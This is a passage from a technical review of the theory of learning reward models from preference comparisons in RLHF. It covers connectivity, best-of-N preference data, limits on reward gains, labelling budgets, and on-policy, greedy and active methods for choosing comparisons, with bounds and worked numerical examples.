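The dataset lacks information about the difference in reward between "left, left" and "left, right". If we code left as 1 and right as 0, these trajectories differ by (0, 1), but every comparison in the dataset has the feature difference (1, −1) or its negative. No multiple of (1, −1) equals (0, 1), so U is infinite without the constant λ. Comparing "left, left" with "right, right" in a tenth of the pairs reduces U to 1.67, and comparing them in half of the pairs reduces it to 1. Since the loss bound is proportional to U/√n, the first design needs about 2.8 times as many comparisons as the second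 for the same bound. The dataset therefore needs coverage of pairs, meaning comparisons that separate the target policy's trajectories from those of a reference policy.

### Margin and connectivity

Pukdee and colleagues extend the idea of coverage to any class of reward functions. They take two functions f and g from the class and measure how much they disagree about reward differences, first on the pairs in the training data and then on the responses that matter at test time. Connectivity is

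λ_conn = min over f and g of (mean squared disagreement on training pairs) / (variance of f − g over test responses to the same prompt).

A low value means that two candidate rewards can look almost the same in training and still differ a lot in use.

If each of m items has its own score and all items have equal weight at test time, λ_conn is mλ₂, where λ₂ is the second eigenvalue of the Laplacian. With linear rewards, λ_conn is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ after rescaling the features by their spread at test time. Because λ_conn depends on the worst-covered direction, it is more demanding than U(π*), which depends only on the direction relevant to one policy.

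If the class contains the true reward and all its functions lie between −B and B, the mean squared error in reward differences on test pairs is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most of order

(κ/λ_conn) · (complexity + log(1 + e^(2B)) · √(log(2/δ)/n)).

The complexity term, Rademacher complexity, measures how well functions in the class can fit random labels, and it typically falls as 1/√n. The typical error then falls only as n^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many comparisons, rather than four times as many as in the linear bound of Zhu and colleagues. If the class does not contain the true reward, the bound has additional terms for the model error, one of which is proportional to κ²/λ_conn.

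To turn this into a bound on ranking accuracy, choose any threshold k. The fit can put a pair in the wrong order only if the true difference is below k or the error is at least k. By Markov's inequality, the second happens for at most a fraction E/k² of pairs, where E is the mean squared error. Therefore

accuracy ≥ (share of pairs with a true difference of at least k) − E/k².

If 95% of pairs differ by at least 0.5 and E is 0.01, the accuracy is at least 95% − 4% = 91%. The first term, the margin, depends on the true reward, and the second depends on connectivity.

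In simulations with 16 items, Pukdee and colleagues kept the true reward fixed and varied how they drew the losing responses. Connectivity was about 4 when they drew losers almost uniformly. It fell to 0.03 when nearly all losers were very bad and to 0.006 when nearly all were very good. Accuracy was poor at both extremes, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy. Choosing losers to maximise connectivity helped only when the reward differences were large.

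They also trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets. Each model was a linear function of fixed embeddings from an 8-billion-parameter language model. The test pairs came from UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions, and were relabeled by a stronger reward model.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
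| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF emphasise safety, so their pairs differ from the test pairs in subject, and low connectivity is a plausible reason for their lower accuracy. But there are only four datasets, and they also differ in who labelled them and how well. PKU-SafeRLHF did slightly better than HH-RLHF with about a quarter of the connectivity. Also, in the version of the measure for arbitrary test pairs, connectivity is 1 when training and test pairs come from the same distribution, yet the value for UltraFeedback's own training pairs was only 0.0009. The smallest eigenvalue may be hard to estimate from 10,000 pairs when the embeddings have thousands of dimensions. The measure looks more useful for spotting a badly matched dataset than for predicting accuracy.

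### When to turn ratings into pairs

When a dataset contains numerical ratings, developers can fit either the ratings or the differences between them. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares the two for datasets with several rated responses per prompt. It assumes that the rating of response a to prompt x is the sum of a learnable part f*(x, a), an arbitrary constant b*(x), and noise. The constant does not affect which response is best, but it can mislead a learner that fits the ratings directly.

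Suppose raters give about 8 points to answers to easy questions and 2 to answers to hard ones, and a long answer is always worth 1 point more than a short answer to the same question. The model wrote long answers to 10% of easy questions and 90% of hard ones. If the reward model can see only the length of an answer, and both kinds of question are equally common, a regression on the ratings estimates that long answers score 3.8 points lower than short ones, because it mixes the effect of difficulty with the effect of length. A regression on differences between answers to the same question gives the correct value of +1.

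For a finite class of candidate functions, Lee and colleagues bound the mean squared error after subtracting each prompt's average. Leaving out numerical constants and a logarithmic factor, the bounds are

- for ratings: ε + (F² + FR)/N_x + s²/N,
- for differences: F²/N_x + (s² + FR)/N.

Here ε is the smallest mean squared error that any candidate can achieve on the ratings, F is the largest value of any candidate, R is the largest rating, s² is the noise variance, N_x is the number of prompts and N is the total number of responses. Fitting differences removes ε, which more data would not reduce, and divides the FR term by the number of responses per prompt. These are upper bounds, so they don't prove on their own that fitting ratings is worse. But Lee and colleagues also give a problem where fitting ratings fails and the loss from fitting differences falls roughly as 1/√N.

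For linear rewards, pairs are the better choice when ratings vary a lot between prompts for reasons unrelated to the response, and direct ratings are better when responses to the same prompt are much alike. If easy and hard questions in the example had the same average rating, both methods would be unbiased, but fitting differences would need about 2.8 times as much data as fitting ratings directly, even with many answers per question, because it would use only the variation in length within each question.

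This does not settle whether to collect comparisons or ratings from people, because the pairwise method here still uses numerical differences. Recording only wins and losses would discard the size of those differences.

### What best-of-N selection does to the reward

Developers often build comparisons by drawing N responses from a base policy, asking a judge for the best one, and pairing it with a rejected response. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) works out which reward a Bradley-Terry fit recovers from these pairs, assuming the judge always picks the response with the highest value under some underlying reward.

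The simplest case draws the rejected response separately from the base policy. Winners and losers are then independent, so the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly, and the fitted reward is the log of a response's probability of being the best of N divided by its probability under the base policy. Let q be the share of the base policy's responses that are no better than the response in question. The probability of being the best of N is q^N minus the same power of the share that is strictly worse. If every single response is rare, the fitted reward is therefore approximately

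(N − 1) log q + constant.

The order is correct, but the sizes of the gaps depend only on N and on ranks within the base policy. A response at the 90th percentile gets the same reward whether it is slightly or vastly better than the median.

| N | Fitted gap, 90th percentile over median | Fitted gap, 99th percentile over 90th |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 4.1 | 0.67 |
| 64 | 37 | 6.0 |

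Using this reward to choose between gambles, or averaging it over responses, would therefore be a mistake. In training with a KL penalty, if the base policy is also the starting policy and τ = 1, multiplying each response's probability by e^r gives exactly the best-of-N distribution, so the reward model has learned to reproduce the selection procedure.

In practice, the rejected response usually comes from the same N candidates, chosen at random or because it is the worst. The better response then wins every comparison, so no finite scores fit best, and the result depends on how the reward model is constrained. In the independent case, the "rejected" response is better in one comparison out of N + 1, and these reversals keep the scores finite. Pukdee and colleagues prove that for bounded rewards the practical versions approach the independent ones as N grows. The mean squared difference is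 at most of order 1/(N − 1) for random rejection and shrinks exponentially when the worst candidate is rejected.

A larger N widens the gaps and makes pairs easier to order, but it also concentrates the winners at the top. Few comparisons then involve two middling responses, and connectivity falls. Pukdee and colleagues recommend a large N when labels are scarce and a small N when generating responses is the bottleneck. They also recommend shaping the base policy so that many of its responses fall between the ones the reward model must later distinguish, because the fitted gap grows with the share of responses in between.

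### How far the reward can rise

The bounds so far compare a policy with a fixed best policy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask instead how much reward M comparisons can add to a starting policy. In their model, every possible response has an independent, normally distributed reward with standard deviation s, and each response is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability p. A policy may diverge from the starting policy by at most K, measured by the KL divergence. Its average gain is then at most

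s√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The part of the minimum that depends on M arises because the M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM suit a given prompt. The learner has no information about other responses, so it can do no better than pick the best of about 2pM normal draws. The maximum of m such draws averages at most s√(2 log m) above the mean. The part that depends on K follows from an inequality that bounds how far an average can shift when a distribution changes by a given divergence. Both arguments hold with and without Bradley-Terry noise.

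For p = 1%, the limit is 3.3 standard deviations with 10,000 comparisons and 4.5 with a million, so a hundred times as much data raises it by only 37%. By the same formula, once K exceeds roughly log(pM), further divergence from the starting policy cannot add reward and makes overoptimisation more likely.

To show that a similar gain is achievable, Aouad and colleagues compare about √(2M) responses with one another and rank them by wins. If K is large enough, the gain approaches s√(2 log(p√(2M))) as the logarithm grows. For very large M, this is within a factor of √2 of the limit. For a million comparisons and p = 1%, the formula gives only 2.3 standard deviations.

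The independence assumption is severe because it excludes reward models that learn general features and can use them to judge responses that never appeared in a comparison. Aouad and colleagues therefore tested the formula on real reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. In place of human judges, they used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to label up to 300,000 pairs, drawn from 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. The square-root-logarithmic curve fitted well (R² of 97% to 99%), and clearly better than linear or square-root growth. It did so even though the pairs did not overlap, which means the reward models must have generalised between responses. The curve has not yet been tested on human labels, and one that flattens this slowly is hard to distinguish from other flattening curves over a limited range.

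### Labelling budgets

None of the guarantees for a fitted reward or a policy is a usable guide to how many comparisons to collect. The bound of Zhu and colleagues leaves the constant C unspecified. Even if C were 1, the bound would require 1.3 billion comparisons for a typical error of 0.1 on the compared pairs, given an embedding with 4,096 dimensions and reward differences of up to 4. The large-sample approximation gives at most 23 million, and 1.6 million if most pairs have similar rewards. The reward model trained on UltraFeedback ordered 82% of test pairs correctly after only 10,000 comparisons, because ordering most pairs takes far less accuracy than estimating every reward difference.

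The connectivity bound is looser still. With ten items, rewards between −1 and 1, and comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, the constants in the proof give about 28 billion comparisons for a typical error of 0.1 with 95% confidence, even without the complexity term. The large-sample approximation gives at most 8,600.

Aouad and colleagues give an upper limit with explicit constants, but it only bounds what data could achieve and doesn't guarantee that data will reach it. The constants in their finite-sample guarantee are unspecified, and for noisy judges they depend on the noise. A developer can learn more by training on growing subsets of a pilot dataset and extrapolating the results, with the square-root-logarithmic curve as a reasonable first choice.

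## From 2023: choosing comparisons while the policy is trained

Suppose a language model can give two excellent responses to a prompt, A and B, and produces each 1% of the time. Its other responses are poor. If developers draw pairs for the judges from this model, only one pair in 5,000 contains both A and B. Collecting 400 such pairs, enough to measure a small difference in reward between A and B with a standard error of 0.1, takes about 2 million comparisons. Indirect evidence from comparisons with the poor responses would cut this to about 870,000 if the rewards of A and B are 5 higher than the rest. But a much smaller first batch is enough to show that A and B beat the others. If a model trained on that batch produces each of them 40% of the time, 32% of new pairs contain both, and 1,250 further comparisons are enough.

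A pessimistic learner avoids responses that its dataset covers poorly, but it never learns whether they are good. From 2023, theorists increasingly studied learners that collect new comparisons of the current policy's responses during training.

### The penalised objective

Most of this work uses the objective from the first section, which subtracts a penalty for departing from the starting policy π_ref. For a single prompt, it is

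J(π) = Σ_y π(y) [r(y) − τ log(π(y)/π_ref(y))].

The section on identifiability gave the optimal policy without a proof. It is π*(y) = π_ref(y)e^(r(y)/τ)/Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If we solve this formula for r(y) and substitute the result into J, π_ref cancels:

J(π) = τ log Z − τ KL(π ‖ π*).

The divergence is zero if π = π* and positive otherwise. So π*, the Gibbs policy for r, is the only optimum, and any other policy's objective value is lower by exactly τ KL(π ‖ π*).

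If π_ref gives two responses equal probability and their rewards differ by 1, lowering τ from 1 to 0.1 raises the better one's share of their combined probability from 73% to 99.995%. Standard implementations set τ between 0.01 and 0.1, according to *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026).

Some training methods replace π_ref with the latest policy after each round. Kim and colleagues point out that every round then multiplies the probabilities by e^(r/τ) again, so K rounds have the same effect as dividing τ by K. In the example with τ = 1, three rounds raise 73% to 95%, and with enough rounds the policy produces only the best response.

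### Optimistic exploration

Optimism is a standard way to explore in ordinary bandits. The learner values each option as highly as the data allow and tries the one that looks best. In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) credit Xiong and colleagues (2023) with the first guarantee for the penalised objective. The learner in Xiong and colleagues' method draws one response from its current best policy and the other from a policy chosen to maximise uncertainty about the difference between the two. When rewards are linear in d features, it needs about d rounds with order d/ε² comparisons in each, and it must compute a new exploring policy in each round. Nobody can compute that policy exactly for a language model, so experiments have often used simplified versions of the method.

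Exploratory preference optimisation, or XPO, which Xie and colleagues published in 2024, puts the optimism into the fitting step. Methods of this kind choose the reward function that maximises

log-likelihood of the comparisons so far + α · (highest penalised value under that reward),

where α is a small weight and some convention fixes the reward's additive constant. If the judge has hardly seen a response, raising its reward barely lowers the likelihood but increases the bonus. The fit therefore overestimates the response, the next policy produces it more often, and the judge's answers soon show whether it is any good. In practice, XPO adds a term to direct preference optimization that makes already sampled responses less likely.

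The guarantees for all these methods grow exponentially with the reward range R, and Xie and colleagues suspected that this was unavoidable.

### Where the exponential comes from

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, trace the problem to converting win probabilities to rewards, which can multiply errors by the curvature constant κ. This constant is about 150 for R = 5 and about 22,000 for R = 10.

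How much this matters depends on the opponent each new response faces. Suppose the starting policy's responses have rewards 10 below the best response's. The best response then beats them 99.995% of the time, and a response 2 below the best beats them 99.97% of the time. To tell the two apart, the learner must distinguish a loss rate of one in 22,000 from one in 3,000. Against an opponent only 1 below the best, the same two responses would win 73% and 27% of the time, but the learner doesn't have such an opponent at the start.

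The algorithm that Chen and colleagues propose, SE-POPO, finds one in stages:

1. Use the starting policy as the opponent.
2. In each of T rounds, draw a prompt, one response from the current policy and one from the opponent, and ask the judge to compare them.
3. After each answer, refit the reward with an optimistic bonus. The bonus is the predicted win rate against the opponent, rather than the predicted reward, of the policy that is optimal under the fitted reward. That policy produces the next response.
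4. After T rounds, make a random mixture of the stage's policies the new opponent, and start again.
5. Return the mixture from the last of about R stages.

Within a stage, the policies' average win rate against the opponent is below the best possible by at most order √(d log(N/δ)/T), up to logarithms. Here N is the number of candidate reward functions, and d is the number of features in which the win probabilities are linear. The bound doesn't contain κ because the learner has not yet converted anything into rewards.

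The conversion uses a lemma. Let y* be the best response and y′ the opponent's. If y is at most 1 better than y′, then

r(y*) − r(y) ≤ 20R · [P(y* ≻ y′) − P(y ≻ y′)].

The proof has three cases. The reward of y exceeds that of y′ by at most 1, so y beats y′ at most 73% of the time. If y* beats y′ at least 80% of the time, the bracket is therefore at least 0.05, and the right-hand side is at least R, which no reward difference exceeds. The same bound holds if y beats y′ less than 45% of the time, because y* always beats y′ at least half the time. In the remaining case, y and y* both have rewards close to that of y′, and the slope of σ at such small differences is well above 1/20.

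When the opponent is much worse than the best response, a policy with nearly the best possible win rate must usually be more than 1 better than the opponent. Each stage therefore improves the opponent by about 1, and after about R stages it is within 1 of the best on nearly all prompts. The lemma then applies, and the total number of comparisons for a policy within ε of the best is at most of order

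dR⁷ log(N/δ)/ε²,

up to logarithms. The error in reward contains three factors of R, from the lemma, from the build-up of errors over the stages, and from the prompts where the opponent is still poor. Squaring them gives R⁶ comparisons per stage, and there are about R stages.

This answers the question of principle, but R⁷ is large. At R = 10 it is 10 million, while κ is 22,000 and κ² is 485 million. Ignoring constants, the new bound is smaller than one proportional to κ² once R exceeds about 7, but smaller than one proportional to κ only once R exceeds about 22. The new bound may also still depend exponentially on R through d. Most earlier results assume that rewards are linear in the features, which generally does not make win probabilities linear in equally few features. Chen and colleagues extend their theorem to a general complexity measure similar to the eluder dimension, but for logistic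 comparisons, the eluder dimension bound given in the section on trajectories contains κ².

They tested the idea by training a language model with 8 billion parameters for three rounds, with a reward model as the judge. On held-out prompts, the model won 73.3% of comparisons, against 73.0% for XPO and 72.4% for direct preference optimization without a bonus. On the public benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0, the scores were 40.1, 38.2 and 36.1, in the same order. These results provide little evidence about the staged opponents, because the tested version drew both responses from the current policy in every round. It also simplified the bonus and dropped it in the third round. They tuned the bonus weights of both exploring methods on AlpacaEval.

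A separate test did vary the opponent. After three rounds of ordinary direct preference optimization, a model trained on pairs from its own current policy beat the starting model 91.2% of the time, compared with 89.4% when one response in each pair came from the starting model. The difference in average reward was larger.

### Why the penalty makes learning faster

The bounds so far require 1/ε² comparisons for a loss of ε, the usual rate in bandit problems. In the penalised problem, however, a policy that is optimal for an estimated reward r̂ falls short by τ KL(π_r̂ ‖ π*), which for small errors is about

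Var(r̂ − r)/(2τ),

where the variance is over the policy's responses. The loss is thus proportional to the square of the error. Take two responses with equal starting probability, a true reward difference of 1 and τ = 1. If the learner overestimates the difference by 0.2, it loses 0.0037, and if it overestimates it by 0.1, it loses 0.00095.

Without a penalty, the learner picks a single response. When the gap between the best two is about as large as the error, it may pick the wrong one and lose the whole gap, so in the worst case the loss is proportional to the error itself. The error shrinks like 1/√t over t rounds, so the loss per round shrinks like 1/√t without a penalty and like 1/t with one. Over T rounds, the total regret is of order √T without the penalty and log T with it. Ignoring constants, reaching a loss of 0.01 per round takes 10,000 comparisons without the penalty and 100 with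 it.

This makes it easier to approach the penalised optimum, but not to find the best response. The penalty keeps some probability on worse responses, so the expected reward of the penalised optimum can be below the best by as much as τ log(1/π_ref(y*)). Reducing this gap to ε requires making τ proportional to ε, and a bound proportional to 1/(τε) then becomes proportional to 1/ε² again.

### Greedy sampling

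Wu and colleagues prove the faster rates without the optimistic or pessimistic estimates that earlier papers used. After each comparison, their algorithm fits the reward by maximum likelihood and uses the Gibbs policy for that fit, with no bonus. It draws the next pair from this policy and the starting policy.

Greedy learners can fail in ordinary bandits because they may stop trying a good option after a few unlucky results. The penalty prevents this. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then for every Gibbs policy π and every response y,

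e^(−1/τ) ≤ π(y)/π_ref(y) ≤ e^(1/τ).

For τ = 1, the learner produces each response at least 37% as often as the starting policy does, however bad its current estimate. It therefore continues to explore without trying to. The regret after T rounds, including the penalty, is at most of order

(1/τ)e^(2/τ) · D log(NT/δ),

where D is the eluder dimension of the class of reward functions.

*When Greedy Sampling Explores* (Wang, Hong and Wang, September 2026) replaced D with log T for the same algorithm. The eluder dimension allows for the worst possible sequence of pairs, but greedy sampling can't produce one for long, because all its policies overlap. After t rounds, the fitted reward has an average squared error of order log(NT/δ)/t under the policies used so far. Any Gibbs policy gives a response at most e^(2/τ) times the probability that an earlier one gave it, so the error that determines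 the next loss is at most e^(2/τ) times that average. Summing 1/t over T rounds gives the factor log T.

Suppose the starting policy is equally likely to produce any of a million responses, and one unknown response has a reward of 1 while the rest have 0. The eluder dimension is about a million, as in the example with trajectories. But for τ = 1, even the optimal policy produces the good response less than three times in a million. A learner that never finds that response loses less than a millionth per round.

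Wang and colleagues also cover judges whose preferences don't fit any reward function. In that case, the learner looks for a penalised version of the von Neumann winner, and the factor e^(2/τ) becomes e^(3/τ).

### As the penalty weakens

In the same example with τ = 0.05, the optimal policy produces the good response 99.8% of the time. A learner that misses it now loses 0.31 per round and has to search through about a million responses to find it. So the exponential growth as τ falls is at least partly real, not just a weakness of the proof.

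Wang and colleagues compare their bound with an optimistic algorithm's bound, which is of order D/τ up to logarithms and does not contain the exponential. Greedy sampling has the smaller bound when e^(2/τ) log T is below the eluder dimension.

| Penalty weight τ | e^(2/τ) | Eluder dimension above which greedy sampling has the smaller bound, for T = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 68 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 500 |
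| 0.2 | 22,000 | 200,000 |
| 0.1 | 485 million | 4.5 billion |

For very small τ, the optimistic algorithm's regret bound levels off at order √(DT), the usual rate without a penalty. In a simulation with three prompts, three responses and directly observed rewards, greedy sampling likewise did better under strong penalties and the optimistic method did better under weak ones. In simulations with six responses and τ = 1, Wu and colleagues found slightly higher regret for greedy sampling than for the optimistic method.

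At the values of τ that developers use, the greedy guarantee is therefore empty, as a version for fixed datasets with explicit constants shows. Wu and colleagues prove that a greedy learner comes within ε of the penalised optimum after

(6/τ)e^(2/τ + 1) · C log(N/δ)/ε

comparisons, where C measures how well the data cover the starting policy's pairs. With perfect coverage (C = 1), a million candidate rewards, ε = 0.01 and 95% confidence, this is about 200,000 for τ = 1 and 130 trillion for τ = 0.1. With τ = 1 there is also little to gain, because the starting policy is never more than 1/(8τ) = 0.125 below the penalised optimum.

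Both papers assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1 in units of the judge's noise, so the best response beats the worst at most 73% of the time and κ is at most 5.1. This small range lets them safely use the starting policy as the opponent, which Chen and colleagues warn against when the range is large.

### Offline and on-policy rates

Kim and colleagues ask how much a learner gains by drawing new pairs from its latest policy, without any bonus. They assume the optimal policy has the form π_ref(y)e^(θ·φ(y)), with d known features φ and unknown weights θ of length at most R, and that τ is about 1/R. They measure coverage by C, the largest factor by which the features can vary more under the optimal policy than under the policy that produces the pairs.

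For an offline learner, whose pairs all come from the starting policy, they prove a lower bound. In the worst case, estimating θ to within ε takes at least order

C/ε²

comparisons, whatever the method. The proof uses a starting policy that almost never produces a response that the optimal policy produces often. Only the few comparisons that include this response give information about its reward.

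An on-policy learner uses direct preference optimization on a fresh batch in each round. If a batch has at least order C comparisons, the first one brings the policy closer to the optimum, where coverage is better. The next batch is then more informative, and the error falls by a constant factor per round until it reaches the limit set by the batch size. The total number of comparisons is of order

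max{R²/ε², C log(R/ε)}.

For C = 1,000, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, the on-policy learner needs about 4,000 comparisons and the offline learner about 100,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. Poor coverage affects the offline learner at every level of accuracy, but for the on-policy learner it mostly adds comparisons at the start. However, the omitted constants are large, and those in the on-policy proof come to at least 2,800d² when errors in θ are measured by ordinary distance.

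The factor 1/ε² is consistent with the 1/ε rate for the penalised objective, because ε in the first is an error in the weights, and the penalised loss is proportional to the square of that error.

Under a further assumption about how quickly coverage improves, the middle rounds can use much smaller batches than the first and last. Kim and colleagues therefore suggest collecting more comparisons early, when coverage is poor, and again at the end, for precision. In their experiments on language models, on-policy training did better than off-policy training.

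On-policy sampling still works poorly if the starting policy rarely produces good responses, because C can grow exponentially with R. To avoid this, Kim and colleagues draw half of the data from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution, computed before training, so that no response's features are badly covered. Two rounds of order dR²/ε² comparisons are then enough, whatever the starting policy's coverage, whereas Xiong and colleagues' method needs about d rounds. But computing the fixed distribution requires solving a separate design problem for each prompt over all its possible responses, which is impractical for long texts.

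### Choosing which pairs to label

Developers can also generate many pairs cheaply and pay judges to compare only the most useful ones. In Zhao and Jun (2026), *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, the learner has a fixed pool of pairs and must predict which response is better in each. Let x be the difference in features between the two responses, so the reward difference is w · x.

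Many earlier methods choose the comparisons that most reduce the uncertainty about w, or about the least certain reward difference. Zhao and Jun object that these criteria ignore how close the difference is to zero. If a confidence interval runs from 1 to 5, the learner already knows which response is better. If it runs from −0.1 to 0.2, the learner doesn't, although this interval is much narrower. They therefore choose the share λ_x of comparisons for each pair to minimise

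max over x of xᵀH⁻¹x/(w · x)², where H = Σ λ_x σ′(w · x)xxᵀ.

The numerator is the variance of the estimated difference per comparison, and the denominator is the square of the true difference. The ratio is therefore proportional to the number of comparisons needed to find the sign of the difference.

Since w is unknown, the algorithm works in rounds. In each round, it estimates w, chooses the shares for that estimate, and drops pairs whose order is already clear, then repeats with twice the precision. It then collects fresh answers to all the comparisons it chose in these rounds and fits the final reward only to those answers. It does this because the confidence intervals are not valid when earlier answers influenced the choice of pairs.

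Let ρ* be the smallest possible value of the criterion. The leading term in the number of labels is ρ*, up to logarithms, so it depends on the actual reward differences rather than on the worst case. Zhao and Jun also prove that any method that works for every w needs at least on the order of 8ρ*/κ labels. The leading term is therefore within a factor of about κ/8 of the best possible. This factor is 19 for reward differences of up to 5 and 2,750 for differences of up to 10.

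The other terms can be much larger. Before the first round, the algorithm collects a warm-up sample to make the confidence intervals reliable. With ten features, 1,000 pairs, differences of up to 1 and 95% confidence, this sample alone takes at least 4 million labels.

A simpler greedy version asks about the pair with the largest value of

(half-width of the confidence interval) − |estimated difference|.

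Zhao and Jun compare the greedy rule with one that always selects the pair with the widest interval. Their example has d unrelated pairs, one with a small difference ε and the rest with a difference of 1. The widest-interval rule needs order d/ε² labels because it measures every pair as precisely as the hardest one, while the greedy rule needs order d + 1/ε². For d = 100 and ε = 0.1, these are 10,000 and 200 labels, ignoring constants and logarithms. Zhao and Jun also report better sample efficiency than existing methods on real preference datasets and synthetic data.

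Predicting every pair correctly is a questionable goal for training a policy. The method spends most of its labels on near-ties, where choosing the wrong response barely lowers the reward. Some pairs may also look like near-ties because the judge overlooked a difference, which more labels would not reveal. Zhao and Jun leave open how the reward model's accuracy affects the trained policy, and suggest designing a criterion for the policy itself.
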